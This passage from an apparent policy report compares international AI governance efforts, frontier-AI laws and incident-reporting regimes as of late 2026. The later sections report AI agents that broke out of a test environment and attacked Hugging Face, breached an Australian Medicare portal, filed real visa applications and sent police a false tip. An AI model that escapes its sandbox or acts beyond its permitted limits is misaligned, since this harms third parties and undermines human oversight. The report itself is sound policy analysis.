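| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The body also reported that only seven countries, the G7 members, had joined all seven initiatives. No other country could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, because the body wanted to measure what happened outside the UN. But the figure of 118 doesn't depend on the G7 statement, and the regional pattern is too lopsided to be an accident of the sample.

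By October 2025 the Friends Group appears to have brought in only six of the 118 countries, all in South-East Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Two of its three African members, Kenya and Nigeria, had already signed at Bletchley Park. The New Delhi summit included a wider range of countries, such as Bangladesh, Bolivia and Fiji.

Signing is a weak form of consent, though, because most of these countries endorsed a text that others had drafted. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026) lists Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, among the New Delhi signatories. The number of governments that signed is little evidence of whether the people who live under them had any say. A better argument for the legitimacy of wide membership is that it brings in information. Officials in Lagos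 know things about how models fail in Hausa or Yoruba that officials in Paris don't, and a process that excludes them will miss those failures.

The worry that companies will move abroad to avoid regulation is the hardest to test, because both frameworks are voluntary and give companies no reason to move. The advisory body argued that governance must "span the globe to be effective" if countries are to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. That might be true of binding rules in the long run. For now, the leading developers are in a handful of countries, so the same duty in the United States, China, Britain and France would cover far more of the danger than a declaration signed by all 193 states. The worry about relocation therefore supports including China much more strongly than it supports including every country.

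### The UN's panel and dialogue

The advisory body made seven recommendations, two of which led to new institutions that every country has a claim on. It proposed a scientific panel to report each year on what AI can do, what risks it poses and where scientists disagree, and a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could compare their approaches and voluntarily share serious AI incidents. The General Assembly approved terms for both in August 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

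The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve "in their personal capacity" rather than as government delegates, unlike the advisers whom countries nominate to the safety report.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. To prepare for it, the United Nations (2026) held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions, a much more public process than the drafting of the Hiroshima code. Safety was one of four themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, the divides between countries and human rights, much as safe AI had been one of seven pillars in New Delhi. IISD (2026), a think tank on sustainable development, reported that the panel warned the meeting that safeguards cannot keep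 pace with AI's growing capabilities.

Secretary-General Guterres had presented the panel's findings a week earlier, warning governments that without shared rules, governments and people would have less say in the outcome. He promised a dialogue "with every nation at the same table", which neither the G7 nor the summit series can offer. Twenty-two months passed between the advisory body's report and the first meeting, more than four times as long as the G7 needed for its code. Much of that time went into setting up institutions, which takes longer than writing a text, but a frontier model can become outdated in the same period.

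Participation also doesn't settle the main disagreement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for an international forum on AI cooperation, covers both the Evian summit and the Geneva dialogue and finds the two leading powers moving further apart. If the United States and China won't agree on a testing method in a group of ten governments, adding 180 more is unlikely to help.

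### Using several groups at once

Governments can use groups of different sizes for different purposes. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* defends a system of many overlapping forums because it offers "agility against setbacks or failures at any single point". The history of both processes gives this some support. The Paris and New Delhi summits neglected severe risks, but the testing institutes kept comparing methods, and the G7 ministers returned to the subject in May 2026.

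The drawback of having many forums is that nobody is responsible for connecting them. The UN advisory body warned that poor coordination could leave the world with "disconnected and incompatible" systems. A ministry with three officials working on AI also can't follow the Friends Group, the summits, the UN dialogue and the OECD at once, so the countries with the least influence benefit least from having many forums.

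In the 2023 Bletchley testing statement, the UK government recorded that the smaller group planned to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, and to help developing countries build their own ability to test. This plan is useful because a small group could do the testing, where trust and skill matter most, while a much larger one received the findings. Governments have done little with it since. Kenya is already in the network of institutes and the Friends Group, and it signed at Bletchley Park. The United States or Britain could easily try out the arrangement by sending Kenya a summary of its tests before a new model goes on sale there.

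## What changed in national law and government policy

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks like the ones companies promised in Seoul in 2024, and the EU requires them to assess and reduce severe risks. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Japan and the United Kingdom still rely mainly on guidance and agreements. The US federal government dropped one reporting requirement in January 2025, then demanded incident reports in October 2026 without specifying a penalty. Some of the new legislation borrows wording from the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, but lawmakers had other reasons to act.

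### The rules at the end of 2026

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | What developers publish | Outside testing | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | A summary of training content; safety frameworks go to the EU's AI Office | Normally expected under the code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
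| Japan | All AI businesses | Nothing required | Not required | Not required | None |
| South Korea | Systems above a computing threshold | Nothing on severe risks; assessments go to the ministry | Not required | A system for handling incidents | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| United Kingdom | No law on frontier models | Nothing required | By agreement with the testing institute | Not required | None |
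| US, federal | Models above a classified threshold | Nothing required | Voluntary government assessment | Demanded since October 2026 | None specified |
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Not required, but companies must describe any they use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
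| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | Not required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Training operations are the calculations a computer performs to build a model, so their number is a rough measure of the model's size. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but not under California's law, which uses the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order.

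The EU's AI Act sets the duties, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month.

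The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure. It requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about its new models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds and the security of model weights. They must summarise their risk assessments for each new model and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally.

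The law does not set a level of safety. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had described the basis of the bill similarly in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), saying that developers define their own protocols, make them public and "then they will have to follow them".

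SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. The act has no similar provision for foreign rules, so a developer can't meet California's requirement by reporting to the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The government can fine a company that ignores an order to correct a violation, but has promised a grace period of at least a year. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate problems and give advice, but the act sets no penalties. In Britain, Labour promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, but more than two years later Prime Minister Burnham was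 still asking companies to be transparent.

The law has therefore converged somewhat, but only narrowly. A large developer that released a frontier model with no process for assessing severe risks would break enforceable duties in the EU, California and probably South Korea, but none specific to frontier AI in Japan or Britain. California is only one state, but its law reaches most of the leading American developers because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

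### Which laws borrowed from the shared texts?

Two laws can be similar because one is based on the other, because both are based on a third text, or because their drafters faced the same problem. A quotation or citation is much better evidence of influence than a similar duty in both laws.

The best evidence is in recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the Act's purpose. It attributes a list of risks to "international approaches", without naming any. One item is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. Another is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", a phrase from the Hiroshima code. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written that last phrase independently. The timing also fits, because EU negotiators reached political agreement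 on the Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after the G7 published the code.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. In June 2023, before either text existed, the European Parliament had voted for rules on foundation models, the broad category that includes frontier models. The G7 and the Bletchley governments helped the EU describe the risks, but the EU was already moving towards regulating the developers.

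The AI Act also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. Later G7 or summit texts can therefore influence EU guidance through a formal process, though the Office can reject a text after considering it.

California's SB 53 describes an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system. The wording of a binding law has therefore converged with an international definition, but this resulted from the OECD's earlier work on definitions, not from the Hiroshima process or the summits.

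The Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. State senator Scott Wiener's press release on the bill mentioned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on testing and safety protocols, and stated that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". All four companies had signed both the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, so the phrase could refer to either or both. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, does link to the Seoul text, but ARI wrote the analysis after the law had passed.

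The summit series appears more clearly in the bill's legislative record, through the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the report's "evidence dilemma" on its first page and later uses the report's categories of risk. Lawmakers therefore had the report in front of them when they voted, but this isn't evidence that it changed any votes, because the dilemma can support either acting or waiting, and the committee relied much more on a working group that California's governor had set up.

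Japan built the Hiroshima principles into its business guidelines in 2024, and its 2025 act calls for guidelines in line with international norms. The connection is direct, but the principles have so far led only to more guidance in Japan. South Korea passed its act seven months after hosting the Seoul summit, and the act's duty to manage risks throughout a system's life resembles what companies promised at the summit. But Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the summit shaped the act.

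### One company's framework, before and after the law

xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, later dropped its draft framework's promise of outside tests without a clear justification. The Seoul text called for an explanation, but no authority could demand one.

Suppose a developer covered by California's law made the same change today:

1. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.
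2. If it published no justification, the state's attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million.
3. If it did publish one, the weaker promise would be lawful, because SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it approaches outside assessment.
4. If it kept the original promise but skipped the tests, it could face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework.

Under California's law, a company therefore has more to lose by breaking a promise than by withdrawing it. This is still an improvement on 2024, because critics can examine the company's public justification. But the law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises, since breaking any of them could now be a violation. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, has a framework for complying with SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling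 Policy, and it is unclear how far the state could enforce the latter.

Violations would also be hard to discover. According to ARI, the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The committee had proposed annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final act does not include them. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions may matter more than the published frameworks, because an engineer who knows that a test never took place is better informed than any outside reader.

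The EU would treat the same change differently. A company that follows the code of practice sends its updated framework to the AI Office within five business days. It also normally needs independent outside evaluators for a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified ones. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, so it can't avoid this expectation by rewriting its own framework. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the potential fine of 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

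### Company practice, the EU market and incidents

Company practice is the best-documented cause of California's law because the Legislature named it. But Wiener had introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The bill would have required safety protocols, the ability to shut a model down and outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then convened the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. California would probably have tried to regulate frontier developers even without the summits.

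The Seoul commitments may still have helped indirectly. Most of the companies' frameworks appeared around the Seoul deadline, and by September 2025 the Legislature could describe such frameworks as normal practice. It is easier to make a company publish a document when most of its competitors already have. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into accountability the state can enforce. This is the most plausible way the Seoul summit could have contributed to a binding law, though lawmakers did not credit the summit in the act's findings.

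California's records contain less evidence of the EU market's influence. Companies already preparing for the AI Act may have found a framework requirement in California easier to accept. But if lawmakers had simply been following the EU, they would probably have adopted its lower computing threshold and its expectation of outside testing.

Incidents and new capabilities best explain federal policy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI to Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The October demand for incident reports came one day after an Anthropic disclosure. There is no sign that the Hiroshima code prompted either decision, although it had asked developers to report incidents three years earlier.

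### What the G7 compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group checks whether members keep selected summit commitments. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage. If every member only partly complied, the result would be 50%.

The 74% that Kirton reported for commitments on AI and quantum computing corresponds to an average of +0.48. Members could reach that average with quite different records. They could fully keep about half of their commitments and partly keep the rest, or fully keep 74% and fail the other 26%.

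The scores also cover only what leaders promised. According to Bitter, digital commitments made up 47% of all commitments in the leaders' 2025 Kananaskis declarations. But the leaders never promised to turn the Hiroshima code into law, so no score measures whether they did. In December 2025, the G7 ministers still described the reporting framework as working through "voluntary actions by AI providers". A government can therefore comply well with its G7 commitments while its rules for frontier developers diverge from those of other members, as American rules did.

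### The attack that fell between the laws

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) calls it the year's clearest case of an agent attacking a system without human instructions. Incident reporting should cover events of this kind.

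California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. A broader category of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered a loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage. Legislators removed that wording, which was the part of the definition most likely to cover a hack.

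The position in the EU is less clear. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. It adds that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the attack, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Such investigations would be an early test of how much the definition covers.

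New York and Illinois, whose law also takes effect at the start of 2027, will give companies only 72 hours to report. But they use essentially the same definition as California, and Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met it, so the shorter deadline may not apply to such events. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it might not have broken a reporting duty in either the EU or the United States, so neither yet passes the legal test for this kind of incident.

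When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then used a general public inbox. Australia had joined the Bletchley testing agreement and the network of testing institutes, but neither gave it a right to a prompt warning. California's SB 53 would not have filled this gap, because it allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government and state bodies but does not mention foreign governments.

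GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training and internal use, and order independent investigations of serious cases. Broader reporting would bring in more events that turn out to be harmless, which would burden an agency with few staff, but it would still be better than a reporting duty that applies only after someone has died.

### Washington's changes of course

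| Date | Federal action | What it meant for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinded Biden's AI order | The duty to share safety test results ended |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements | Voluntary government tests before release |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on frontier AI | Voluntary assessment, with no licensing requirement |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A binding licence requirement, withdrawn on 30 June |
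| August 2026 | Framework for "covered frontier models" | Voluntary, and unpublished |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | A "morally binding" promise of controls and audits |
| 9 October 2026 | Demand for incident reports | An obligation, according to the White House task force |

Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that, under the May agreements, companies may give the government versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can then measure what a model can do if someone gets past its protections. This testing is closer to what governments planned at Bletchley Park than anything in the state laws, but it depends on the companies' consent.

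Under the June executive order, developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they first release a covered model to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The order also doesn't publicly define a covered model, so a foreign government can't align its rules with the American ones.

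The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that companies now face a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Its best evidence is OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the export controls. OpenAI may have agreed with the government about the risks, but it had also just seen the government restrict a competitor's models. The August framework did little to clarify the rules because the government kept it private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

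The September accord went back to self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers board oversight as well as the promised controls and audits.

### The October demand for incident reports

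On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI, told developers to disclose incidents and fix any harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

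The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

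On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published more detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices are all voluntary, and one is to notify the government. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies also define near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

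This definition appears to cover both the visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face. The broadest US definition of an AI incident is therefore in voluntary federal guidance, while California's SB 53, which carries fines, uses a much narrower one. SB 53 allows the state to accept a stricter federal rule, so California could bring the two definitions closer if the federal government made its standard binding.

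The main difficulty with incident reporting, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is that a report explaining what failed and what engineers knew is useful both for preventing the next incident and for suing or prosecuting the company. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. This is reasonable if the protection covers the contents of the report and not the conduct itself. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for poor security by reporting it promptly.

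Reports can also come late because companies are slow to notice a problem. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect this until late September and reported it in early October. California's 15-day limit starts at discovery, so it would not have shortened most of that delay. The federal guidance addresses this better than the state law because it asks companies to monitor their agents for unexpected activity and keep the evidence.

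By 12 November the task force had reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but had not announced any standards. The Straits Times suggested that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements "appears to be shifting". The change is welcome for allies but insecure, because the administration created the duty by issuing a statement and can drop it the same way. The published practices call for companies to coordinate with affected parties, which could include a foreign government whose systems an agent has breached. They don't commit the US government to passing on the reports it receives.
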